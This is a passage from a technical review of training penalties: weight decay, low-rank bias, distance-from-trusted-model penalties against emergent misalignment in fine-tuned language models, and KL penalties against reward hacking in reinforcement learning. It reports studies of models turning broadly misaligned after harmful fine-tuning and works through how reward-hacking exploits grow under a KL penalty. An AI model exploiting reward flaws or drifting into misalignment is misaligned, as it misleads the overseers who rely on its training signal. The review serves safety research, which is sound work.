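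Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly, so decay can't be the whole explanation of grokking. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They also point out that modular arithmetic is unusual in having two clearly separate groups of circuits with nothing in between. A language model relies on many circuits at once, which differ in how large their weights must be and how fast they are learned, so changing the decay might strengthen some wanted behaviours and weaken others.

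Even in modular addition, weight decay only changes how likely each solution is. In *Clustering and Alignment*, Muşat (2024) trained a tiny network that represents each number as a point in a plane, using 100 random starts at each of four levels of decay. Depending on the level of decay, the points formed a circle in between 0 and 18 of the 100 runs, and those runs generalised better on average. The other runs ended in grids, often imperfect ones, or in less orderly arrangements.

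### Low rank and smaller subnetworks

In parts of a network that multiply weight matrices together, a small norm tends to mean a low rank. A product x = mv of two weights shows why. For a fixed x, the penalty (λ/2)(m² + v²) is smallest when m and v have the same size, where it equals λ|x|. So a squared penalty on the factors acts as an absolute-value penalty on the product. The pull of a squared penalty on x itself would weaken as x approached zero, but this penalty pulls x towards zero with constant force λ.

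For matrices, the corresponding quantity is the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out the simple case of a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs. If the best fit to the data has a singular value s, weight decay of strength λ reduces it to s − λ, or to zero if s is no greater than λ. With λ = 0.4, a value of 1 becomes 0.6 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. With a single matrix in place of the product, these values would become 0.71 and 0.21, and the rank would not change.

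Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, which determine how information from other words affects each word. The paper proves that the loss with decay on the two factors and the loss with a penalty on the singular values of their product have matching local minima. It also proves that under idealised training the difference between the two penalties vanishes exponentially fast, so the effect starts long before training converges. In a small transformer trained with AdamW, stronger decay on the attention layers gave products of lower rank. Kobayashi and colleagues also found signs of the effect in the published weights of Llama 2. According to the paper's abstract, low rank in attention can damage a language model's performance, and setting decay separately for those layers helps. This unintended bias first removes what the model does weakly along many directions, so a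 wanted behaviour that depends on many weak signals would suffer before a shortcut that depends on one strong signal.

When three or more matrices are multiplied together, training may be unable to undo the loss of rank. One example is a product of three equal weights, x = a³. Moving a slightly away from zero lowers the training loss by an amount proportional to a³ but raises the penalty by an amount proportional to a². For small enough a, the rise in the penalty is larger, so zero is a local minimum for any positive penalty strength λ. *Implicit bias of SGD in L₂-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) shows that in networks made of matrices, the penalised loss can have separate minima with different ranks.

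Training on randomly chosen examples can make the network jump from one of these minima to another of lower rank, but not back. If, by chance, every example drawn over a long stretch comes from the same few columns of the matrix the network has to reproduce, decay shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. When examples from them return, their gradients are too weak to bring the weights back. Wang and Jacot prove that, for small enough λ and η, a run that enters the region around the minima of rank r or less never leaves it, and that every run eventually enters it.

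In the paper's experiments, the lower-rank solution was the correct one. The researchers trained a three-layer network to fill in the missing entry of a 2-by-2 matrix, using strong decay and a high learning rate. At various points they copied the network and finished training the copies with gentler settings. The network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Copies made before the jump got the missing entry wrong, and copies made after it got it right. But the theorem covers every rank from 1 upwards, including ranks too low to fit the data, so the researchers advise training "long enough (but not too long)". They also warn that the average wait for a jump can easily be "absurdly large". The proof depends on drawing each example independently, whereas most training programs shuffle the data and go through all of it before repeating any. These jumps may therefore be rare in practice.

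*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) shows that gradient noise can have a similar effect without any decay. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, their gradients are zero for most common activation functions, so the neuron stays switched off. If two neurons in the same layer have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. In both cases the network is equivalent to a smaller one, and gradient descent can't leave this state.

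Noise can also draw training towards such states, because it gets weaker close to them. Suppose each step multiplies a small weight by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the weight, so over many steps the weight almost certainly shrinks towards zero. The paper applies this to a loss with two minima and a ridge between them, ¼(θ² − μ)². With μ = 1 and θ = w − 2, this is the loss of the running example. If the noise is proportional to the distance from the ridge, with a factor ζ greater than √(2μ), or about 1.41, training leaves both minima and settles on the ridge, where the training loss is higher. The paper's theory has no decay term, but adding one would increase the curvature towards the smaller network by λ, so decay should make this kind of collapse easier.

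Chen and colleagues found large groups of neurons in image classifiers that had become nearly identical during training, and higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Runs that spent longer at a high learning rate reached higher test accuracy once the rate came down. They therefore regard this collapse as mostly useful, because it keeps the network from fitting noise in the data. The smaller network may have lost the capacity to memorise, which could help keep training out of an undesired region, but it may instead have lost what it needed to do better than a shortcut.

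### Does decay make networks abandon shortcuts?

If shortcuts needed more norm than the intended solutions, weight decay would remove them just as it removes memorisation. Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, an unrefereed preprint, make this claim and derive a waiting time from it. If V_sc is the squared norm of the shortcut solution and V_st that of the intended one, and decay shrinks the first at a steady rate, it reaches the second after a number of steps on the order of

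(1/(ηλ)) log(V_sc/V_st).

The derivation requires V_sc to be larger than V_st, but the paper contradicts itself about this. It defines the shortcut as having the larger norm, reasoning that a shortcut concentrates large weights on a few cues. But it assumes the shortcut has the smaller norm when explaining why training finds the shortcut first, and again when applying the theory to language models.

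The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured border around each image. In training, the colour matched the class 95% of the time. Clean accuracy, measured on images without borders, shows how well the network does without this cue. The researchers trained a small convolutional network for 200 epochs at seven strengths of decay and repeated part of the experiment with ResNet-18, a larger standard network. They also tested CelebA, a set of photographs of faces. The network had to recognise smiles and could use hair colour as a shortcut, so they measured accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

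| Test | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, clean accuracy | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, clean accuracy | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, clean accuracy | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |
| CelebA, worst group | 89.1% | 88.0% | 87.0% |

The theory predicts the best results at intermediate decay, but clean accuracy in the small network was highest at weak decay. A figure caption in the paper, however, places the peak in the middle. The theory also predicts a waiting time proportional to 1/λ, but the correlation was −0.43. On Waterbirds, where a photograph's background hints at the bird's species, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every decay strength.

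The ResNet-18 results fit the prediction, with clean accuracy rising by 4 to 10 percentage points from weak to intermediate decay. But weight decay often makes a network better at recognising objects even when no shortcut is involved, and this also raises clean accuracy. Nor does a falling norm show that the network has dropped the shortcut. With λ = 0.1, the norm of ResNet-18 fell from its peak by 66% with batch normalisation and by 67% with group normalisation, yet clean accuracy was 78.1% with batch normalisation and 50.5% with group normalisation.

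The training data affected clean accuracy more than weight decay did. With λ fixed at 0.1, the small network's clean accuracy was 78.2% when the border matched the class half of the time and 58.5% when it matched 95% of the time. When the border always matched, clean accuracy was 10.2%, about chance for ten classes. There, the border alone is enough to fit the training data, and shrinking the weights did not lead the network to use anything else. Truong and Truong attribute the negative results on faces and birds to the lack of a clear difference in norm between the solutions. That may be correct, but if developers can establish the difference only after training, they can't use the theory to predict whether decay will help.

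### Broad and narrow misalignment

In emergent misalignment, the undesired solution may be the one with the smaller norm. A model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one field, such as bad medical advice, could fit them by misbehaving only in that field or everywhere. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that broad misalignment requires a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable.

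If that holds in general, a penalty on the size of the change favours the worse outcome. Kaczér and colleagues do not test this inference, because none of the five defences they compare is weight decay. It applies most directly to LoRA, where decay penalises the change itself. When fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, decay penalises their total norm, and the solution with the smaller change may not have the smaller total norm.

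The strength of the penalty matters too. At the settings common in short fine-tuning runs, decay is too slow to have much influence on either outcome. A very strong penalty would suppress both, since making no change incurs the smallest penalty, but the model would then learn little from any fine-tuning data, including harmless data. The danger lies at intermediate strengths, where the penalty influences how the model fits the harmful examples but is too weak to stop it from fitting them.

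## Penalties for moving away from a trusted model

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, where a model has no useful behaviour to preserve. Fine-tuning usually starts from a model whose behaviour the developer already accepts, so a penalty can instead measure how far training has moved from that model. Such a penalty, R(w), is zero at the trusted model's weights, w₀, and it protects different things depending on how it measures change from the trusted model.

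### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure is the squared distance between the weights, known as L2-SP (SP for "starting point"):

R(w) = ‖w − w₀‖²

*Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that penalising distance from the pretrained weights works much better than ordinary weight decay when fine-tuning image classifiers, and that it still helps when combined with early stopping.

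L2-SP charges the same price for moving any weight, although some weights matter far more than others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced, therefore gives each weight its own price:

R(w) = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w₀,ᵢ)²

The importance Fᵢ of weight i is the average squared gradient, with respect to that weight, of the log-probability that the trusted model gives to answers on its old task. Moving a weight by 0.1 from its trusted value adds 0.5λ to the penalty if Fᵢ = 100, but only 0.00005λ if Fᵢ = 0.01. For small image classifiers, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found that 200 examples were enough to estimate F. However, the developer has to choose those examples, and the penalty protects only the behaviour they cover.

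The third measure compares what happens inside the two models. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call it LDIFS:

R(w) = average over inputs x of ‖Φ_w(x) − Φ_w₀(x)‖²

Here Φ_w(x) is a long vector made by concatenating the activations from several layers. Mukhoti and colleagues preferred LDIFS to L2-SP because two models with very different weights can compute nearly the same function. They conjectured that activations would be a better guide to what a model has retained, and their experiments on image models supported this. Without a penalty, fine-tuning CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to read house numbers lowered its average accuracy on eight other datasets by 11.1 percentage points. The drop was 2.8 points with L2-SP and 0.7 with LDIFS. All three versions read between 96.5 and 97.3%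 of the house numbers correctly. The LDIFS models' weights had moved further than those of the L2-SP models, but their activations had moved less.

The last measure looks only at outputs. If p is the trusted model's probability distribution over possible next words and q is the new model's, the KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

and R is its average over the positions in a set of texts. Suppose the trusted model answers "yes" with probability 90% and "no" with 10%. A new model that gives "yes" 80% has a divergence of 0.04, and one that gives it 10% has a divergence of 1.76. The order of p and q affects the result, and developers use both orders.

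EWC approximates a KL penalty on the old task's data. For a small move away from w₀, the KL divergence is approximately ½(w − w₀)ᵀF(w − w₀), where F is now a full matrix of importances. EWC keeps only the diagonal of this matrix. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further from w₀.

### Weight decay on LoRA factors

With LoRA, ordinary weight decay is an anchored penalty because it shrinks only the low-rank addition to the original weights. The model uses W₀ + BA, where W₀ is an original weight matrix and the product BA is the addition, and training usually starts with B = 0.

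As Kobayashi and colleagues showed for attention layers, decay on two factors acts as a penalty on the sum of their product's singular values. This sum is called the nuclear norm, written ‖BA‖\* for the update, and it obeys

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖BA‖\*

For a given update, the two sides are equal when B and A are chosen to minimise the penalty. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) applies this to LoRA, where the equivalence holds only for updates whose rank LoRA can represent. *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (2025) relates this to full fine-tuning with the same penalty. LoRA can reach the best solution for full fine-tuning with that penalty only if the solution's rank is within LoRA's limit.

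If gradient descent takes steps small enough that the penalised loss never rises, the argument from the section on weight decay gives a bound on the update:

‖BA‖\* ≤ L(w₀)/λ + ½‖A₀‖²

where A₀ is the initial value of A. With a starting loss of 2 and λ = 0.01, the first term alone is 200. An update of rank 32 could have singular values averaging more than 6 without violating the bound, so it excludes very little.

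Weight decay is also nearly as slow here as in the short fine-tuning runs described earlier. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) points out that multiplying both factors by 1 − ηλ multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)², so the product decays only about twice as fast as each factor.

### The running example with an anchor

Suppose the trusted model is the good solution of the running example, w = 1. The penalty (λ/2)(w − 1)² changes the gradient to

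(w − 1)[(w − 2)(w − 3) + λ]

The factor w − 1 is still there, so the good minimum stays at exactly 1 for every λ. The ridge and the bad minimum are the points where the bracket is zero:

w = (5 ± √(1 − 4λ))/2

| λ | Good minimum | Ridge | Bad minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.11 | 2.89 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.28 | 2.72 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Above λ = 0.25 the bad basin is gone, and every run ends at 1. Ordinary decay removes the basin at a lower strength, about 0.151, because the bad minimum is further from zero than from 1, so the pull there is stronger. But at that strength, ordinary decay also moves the good minimum to 0.94.

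If the task requires w = 3, the same penalty makes the task impossible to learn, because no starting point leads there once the penalty's strength exceeds 0.25. If the trusted model is itself at w = 3, perhaps because it already relies on a shortcut, a strong penalty removes the good basin instead and preserves the trusted model's fault.

In practice, the trusted model seldom fits the new data already. A better picture of fine-tuning on harmful examples may be a loss with a single minimum at the bad solution, such as ½(w − 3)². A run that starts at 1 then slides all the way to 3. With the anchored penalty it settles at

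w = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ)

which is 2.6 for λ = 0.25 and 2 for λ = 1. If behaviour turns bad at 2, as in the original example, keeping the model on the good side requires λ above 1. The penalty now holds the weight partway down a slope, and how well the model learns the new data depends on the same coefficient as how safe it stays.

### A test on harmful fine-tuning data

Kaczér and colleagues tested two of these penalties, KL divergence and LDIFS, against emergent misalignment. They took the point of view of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent broad misalignment while still letting customers teach the models unusual behaviour. Unusual behaviour here includes narrow misbehaviour, which stands in for any specialised behaviour that the original model lacks.

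They fine-tuned the versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. Each run made one pass over 5,400 examples, using LoRA with rank 32. Both penalties compared the new model with the original on these examples, so neither measured behaviour on other subjects. The original model's outputs are easy to obtain, because switching off the LoRA addition restores the original model.

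To measure broad misalignment, the researchers asked each model 24 open-ended questions, consisting of eight questions in three formats. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. For narrow misbehaviour, they used 30 held-out questions from the same field as the training data. The results for the 7B model, in per cent of answers, come from single runs with λ = 0.1 for KL and λ = 1 for LDIFS:

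| Training data | Questions | No penalty | KL | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | General | 4.01 | 0.38 | 3.64 |
| Code | Same field | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.98 |
| Legal | General | 25.29 | 2.21 | 26.75 |
| Legal | Same field | 22.73 | 8.73 | 22.03 |
| Medical | General | 19.75 | 1.58 | 20.21 |
| Medical | Same field | 51.73 | 35.77 | 51.27 |
| Security | General | 26.25 | 2.04 | 24.42 |
| Security | Same field | 16.83 | 6.57 | 17.70 |

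The KL penalty removed between 90 and 92% of the general misalignment on every dataset, while LDIFS changed almost nothing. The KL models were also far more coherent, so the drop did not come from incoherent answers, which do not count as misaligned. After training on legal advice, for example, the penalty cut incoherent answers to the general questions from 22.67 to 2.25%.

Every run, including those in the "No penalty" column, used weight decay of 0.01 on the LoRA factors. Over roughly 340 steps, that decay removed less than 0.07% of the update. The "No penalty" results therefore also show that weight decay at a common setting does not prevent emergent misalignment.

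Without a penalty, the larger 32B model was more misaligned, at 35 to 41% on the three advice datasets. The KL penalty reduced misalignment to between 2.5 and 5.8% on these datasets, and from 4.18% to zero on code. It again suppressed the narrow behaviour, from 64.33 to 37.67% on medical advice and from 31.33 to 7.67% on legal advice. The 32B results do not include LDIFS.

The choice of λ = 0.1 matters a great deal, as a sweep on the 7B model shows:

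| λ for KL | Medical, general | Medical, same field | Code, general | Code, same field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 4.01 | 51.60 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 1.08 | 52.50 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 0.54 | 50.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.38 | 25.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.04 | 7.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 5.68 |

As λ rises, the general misalignment disappears before the narrow misbehaviour does. On code, λ = 0.03 removed 87% of the general misalignment and almost none of the narrow misbehaviour. On medical advice, no setting separated the two as well. At λ = 0.03 half of the general misalignment remained, and at 0.1 the model had lost almost a third of the narrow misbehaviour. A developer who wants no harmful advice in any field would count that loss as a benefit.

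This order is the reverse of what the evidence on weight norms suggested for a penalty on the size of the change, so a penalty on outputs evidently favours different solutions. One possible reason is that the broad misbehaviour is a weaker side effect of the same shift, so reducing the shift brings the misbehaviour below the judge's threshold first. Kaczér and colleagues did not test this.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. For legal advice at λ = 0.1, the sweep gives 2.96%, while the main results give 2.21%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores can change substantially when a different judge or threshold is used on the same answers. When Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o judge a subset again, the absolute scores changed but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Scoring choices are unlikely to explain a tenfold reduction on all four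 datasets, though they might explain small differences between methods.

### The cost on harmless tasks

A KL penalty discourages useful changes in behaviour as well as harmful ones. To find out how much this matters, Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In the mildest version, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. In the hardest, all four operators mean something else. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the 7B model to between 30 and 38% correct on the three altered versions, and LDIFS did as well. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0, 1 and 0%, the same as before training. When the operators kept their usual meanings, the KL model scored 48.2%, against 37.0% without the penalty, so the penalty had stopped the model from learning the new rules but had not broken its arithmetic.

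The result was different for Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in the data used to train chat models. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Faroese passages. The original model got no answers exactly right, compared with 41.60% after fine-tuning without a penalty and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. Each figure comes from one run, but five repeats without a penalty averaged 40.68% with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the penalty almost certainly did not reduce accuracy here.

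Initial scores were near zero on both tasks, so a low initial score does not predict whether the penalty will interfere with learning. The penalty's effect more likely depends on how much the correct answers contradict the original model. A model that is confident that 4 + 2 equals 6 has to give up that answer, whereas one that reads Faroese badly may be uncertain and may already give the correct answers some probability, because they are passages from the text it is given. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not separate it from other differences between the tasks.

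A smaller test used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model on school mathematics, with three random seeds. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty. With a penalty, it reached 88% at a coefficient of 0.1, 78% at 0.3 and only 61% at 1.0, which is lower than before training. The researchers leave open how much the penalty would reduce performance on real tasks. A company that applies the same penalty to every customer's data risks it working well for most customers but failing without warning for those with the most unusual needs.

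### Why output distance worked and activation distance did not

Kaczér and colleagues did not establish why the two penalties behaved so differently, and every explanation so far is partly conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that LDIFS was too weak. The experiments varied its coefficient from 0.01 to 1, but the medical model's general misalignment stayed between 20.2 and 21.7%, and its narrow misbehaviour between 51 and 53%. A strong penalty on the wrong quantity would probably have damaged something. A large enough coefficient would stop most learning, because a network can hardly change its outputs if its activations stay the same at regularly spaced layers. The coefficients tested seem to have been well below that level.

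The coefficients of the two penalties are not comparable either. KL divergence has the same unit as the training loss, whereas the size of a squared activation distance depends on how large a particular model's activations happen to be. For KL it is even possible to calculate the ideal result. If the training answers to a prompt follow the distribution q and the original model's answers follow p₀, the distribution π that minimises the training loss plus λKL(p₀‖π) is

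π = (q + λp₀)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 0.1, this is a mixture of ten parts training data and one part original model. An answer that always appears in the training data, and that the original model gave 1% of the time, would reach a probability of 91%. If the two distributions in the penalty were in the other order, it would reach 99.6%.

On this calculation, a coefficient of 0.1 should barely have hindered the altered arithmetic, but the model learned none of it. Perhaps training was still far from the ideal result after one pass over the data. Or the penalty may have been stronger than 0.1 suggests, for example if the program summed it over all the words of an answer but averaged the loss. Either way, KL at 0.1 may be a strong penalty and LDIFS at 1 a weak one, so it would be fairer to compare them at settings that suppress the narrow behaviour equally.

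Another explanation is that LDIFS penalises all shifts of a given length equally, whatever their direction. If a small shift along a few directions is enough to make a model malicious, as the experiments with rank-1 additions suggest, LDIFS penalises that shift only slightly even though it changes the outputs a great deal. An activation penalty can work when it is aimed at the right features. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average by penalising only selected features. It also used a coefficient of 13,000, so its success fits both explanations.

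A less likely explanation for LDIFS's failure is that it compared the models on the wrong inputs. The KL penalty used the same inputs and worked. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of what shapes emergent misalignment, also found that fine-tuning shifts activations in moderately to highly similar ways on training questions and on unrelated test questions. Holding the activations in place on the training questions should therefore restrain them on the test questions too.

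### When the penalty ends

A model fine-tuned with a KL penalty may still be easy to misalign later. Kaczér and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others in which the penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spread after minimal further training without the penalty.

In the version of the running example with two minima, a model that the penalty has kept at 1 stays there when the penalty ends, because the ridge at 2 blocks it. With the single-minimum loss ½(w − 3)², there is no ridge, so the weight slides to 3 once the developer removes the penalty. The reported result looks like the second case, as does Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a well-aligned solution with a similarly low training loss. If this reading is correct, the penalty keeps the model out of the undesired region only while it is active, so a developer has to keep it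 on for as long as anyone trains the model on harmful data.

How quickly misalignment comes and goes may partly depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. The researchers traced most of this effect to a difference in answer length. After they evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could again take the models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. It would be worth checking whether answer length also affects how quickly misalignment returns after a KL penalty.

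The distinction between the two cases also matters for penalties designed to fade. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that decays during training to stop a model from picking up hidden traits from its training data, and examines how the penalty's timing and strength affect the trade-off between learning the task and suppressing the trait. A fading penalty makes sense if the early steps determine which basin the model enters. But if the data keep pushing the model towards the unwanted behaviour, it may acquire that behaviour once the penalty has faded.

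### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Emergent misalignment may partly be a form of forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases some of the good behaviour learned in earlier training. Even harmless data can have a slight effect. Training on secure code raised the 7B model's rate of misaligned answers to the general questions from 0.08% to 1.34%. Research on forgetting offers a second test of which measure of distance matters.

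Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared many measures in a small network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer, so the network could solve the task perfectly with many different output distributions. The researchers recorded how much accuracy it lost on clothing and how far it had moved from the original. For each measure they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

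| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, KL(original‖new) | 0.96 |
| Outputs, KL(new‖original) | 0.93 |
| Weights, scaled by importance as in EWC | 0.58 |
| Activations, squared distance | 0.55 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

They measured the KL divergence only on digits, yet it predicted the damage on clothing. A penalty on fine-tuning data relies on this kind of prediction to protect behaviour elsewhere. The low value for activations agrees with the failure of LDIFS in language models. It is harder to reconcile with the success of LDIFS in image models, where Mukhoti and colleagues reported a strong correlation between activation distance and forgetting.

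Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reducing the KL divergence reduces forgetting, since a correlation doesn't prove that it does. They calculated the set of labels that solves the even-odd task perfectly while staying as close as possible to the original network's outputs. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than any other method they tried.

They also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on fixed answers, even without a KL penalty. In experiments with a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, reinforcement learning left performance on older benchmarks nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning on fixed answers reached similar scores on the new tasks only when performance on the older benchmarks fell considerably.

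Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and is otherwise wrong. Keeping only the correct answers changes their probabilities to 75% and 25%, a KL divergence from the original of log(1/0.4) = 0.92. No other distribution with only correct answers is closer to the original. Training on a dataset that contains only the rarer answer would push that answer's probability to 100%, with a divergence of 2.30. They prove that, under suitable conditions and with a reward of either 0 or 1, reinforcement learning converges to the closest policy that always earns the reward.

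In the language models, KL divergence accounted for less of the variation in forgetting, with an R² of 0.71. A parallel study, *Retaining by Doing* (2025), confirmed that reinforcement learning moves models less and makes them forget less, but found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A linear fit with that correlation explains 27% of the variation, and some models with a larger divergence forgot less than others with a smaller one. Limiting KL divergence therefore makes a model less likely to lose earlier behaviour, but two models at the same distance from the original can have lost very different amounts.

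## KL penalties in reinforcement learning

A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn any flaw in its proxy reward along with the task. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty that anchors the policy π to the trusted model π₀ from which training started. Training then maximises

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the proxy reward for answer y and E_π is the average over answers drawn from π. This objective has an exact solution, from which one can work out which flaws in the reward the penalty guards against.

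### The best policy under the penalty

The solution multiplies the trusted model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging, r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

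E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose that the trusted model produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers, and that the exploit earns a reward of 1 while every other answer earns 0. The penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the exploit by e^(1/β). The exploit's share of answers rises from 0.1% to 0.27% with β = 1, to 12.9% with β = 0.2, and to 95.7% with β = 0.1. It makes up more than half of the answers once β falls below 0.145. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer in the trusted model, at one in a million answers, that threshold would only halve, to 0.072.

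The KL penalty also never rules an answer out. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if π₀ gives every answer some probability, so does π\*. The paper presents this as protection against losing good answers, but it means that bad answers keep some probability too.

The penalty is stronger against exploits that need many unusual words, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each word. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) relies on this in a method for training a model to reason without an answer key. The method rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's own attempts, and a model can earn that reward by giving the same answer every time. The paper proves that if the model forces agreement by degrading its reasoning, and the reasoning departs noticeably from the trusted model at a fixed share of positions,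 the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. Changing only the short final answer would incur a much smaller penalty, so the method excludes those words from the learning signal.

### Errors that do no harm

Let the proxy reward be r = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. Suppose that under π₀ the two are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². The factor e^(r/β) splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so V and X remain independent under π\*. Multiplying the density of V by e^(V/β) changes its exponent to

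−V²/(2σ_V²) + V/β = −(V − σ_V²/β)²/(2σ_V²) + constant

which is again a Gaussian with the same variance, but with mean σ_V²/β. The average true value therefore rises by its variance divided by β, and the average error by σ_X²/β. The KL divergence is (σ_V² + σ_X²)/(2β²).

If both variances are 1, β = 1 gives a true value of 1 and a proxy reward of 2, at a KL of 1. With β = 0.5, the true value is 2, the proxy reward is 4 and the KL is 4. The proxy reward overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but a weaker penalty always yields a better model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this conclusion beyond Gaussians. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If V and X are independent, neither has a heavy tail, V has no upper limit and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution,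 then the true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a penalty only holds back useful learning.

### Rare answers with enormous errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Suppose the proxy reward has a heavy tail and a finite mean under the trusted model. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target M and any ε > 0, there is then a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the trusted model is below ε.

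A worked case shows how. Suppose that the error exceeds x with probability x⁻², for x of at least 1. Under the trusted model, an error above 10⁶ has a probability of 10⁻¹². Let a new policy raise this to 10⁻⁴, keeping the relative probabilities of all answers above the threshold, and likewise of all answers below it. The KL divergence is

10⁻⁴ log(10⁻⁴/10⁻¹²) + (1 − 10⁻⁴) log[(1 − 10⁻⁴)/(1 − 10⁻¹²)] ≈ 0.00184 − 0.00010 ≈ 0.0017

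in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One answer in 10,000 now has an error of at least a million, which raises the average proxy reward by at least about 100. For this distribution the errors above the threshold average two million, so the rise is actually about 200. The penalty would outweigh such a gain only if β were above 100,000. The true value hardly changes, because 9,999 answers in 10,000 come from almost the same distribution as before.

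Moving the threshold further out reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain. If the policy raises the probability of an error above 10⁹ from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the proxy reward still rises by 200, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0000024. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that with Gaussian rewards, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. With σ = 1, a rise of 100 therefore requires a KL divergence of at least 5,000 nats.

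The theorem does not require the error to be independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues apply it to language models by assuming that each word only extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for ordinary training on human feedback. Their conclusion that the model gains nothing of real value also requires the true value to have a light tail, because its average must then approach the trusted model's average as the KL divergence approaches zero.

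The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find one. In the worked case, the program would first have to come across an answer that the trusted model gives once in a trillion attempts. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow large, which might let the true value rise too. They are more worried about programs that cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold it at a target. Once the proxy reward is large, making the hacked answers more extreme and the ordinary ones worse can bring a higher score than hacking less often.

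### The tails of real reward models

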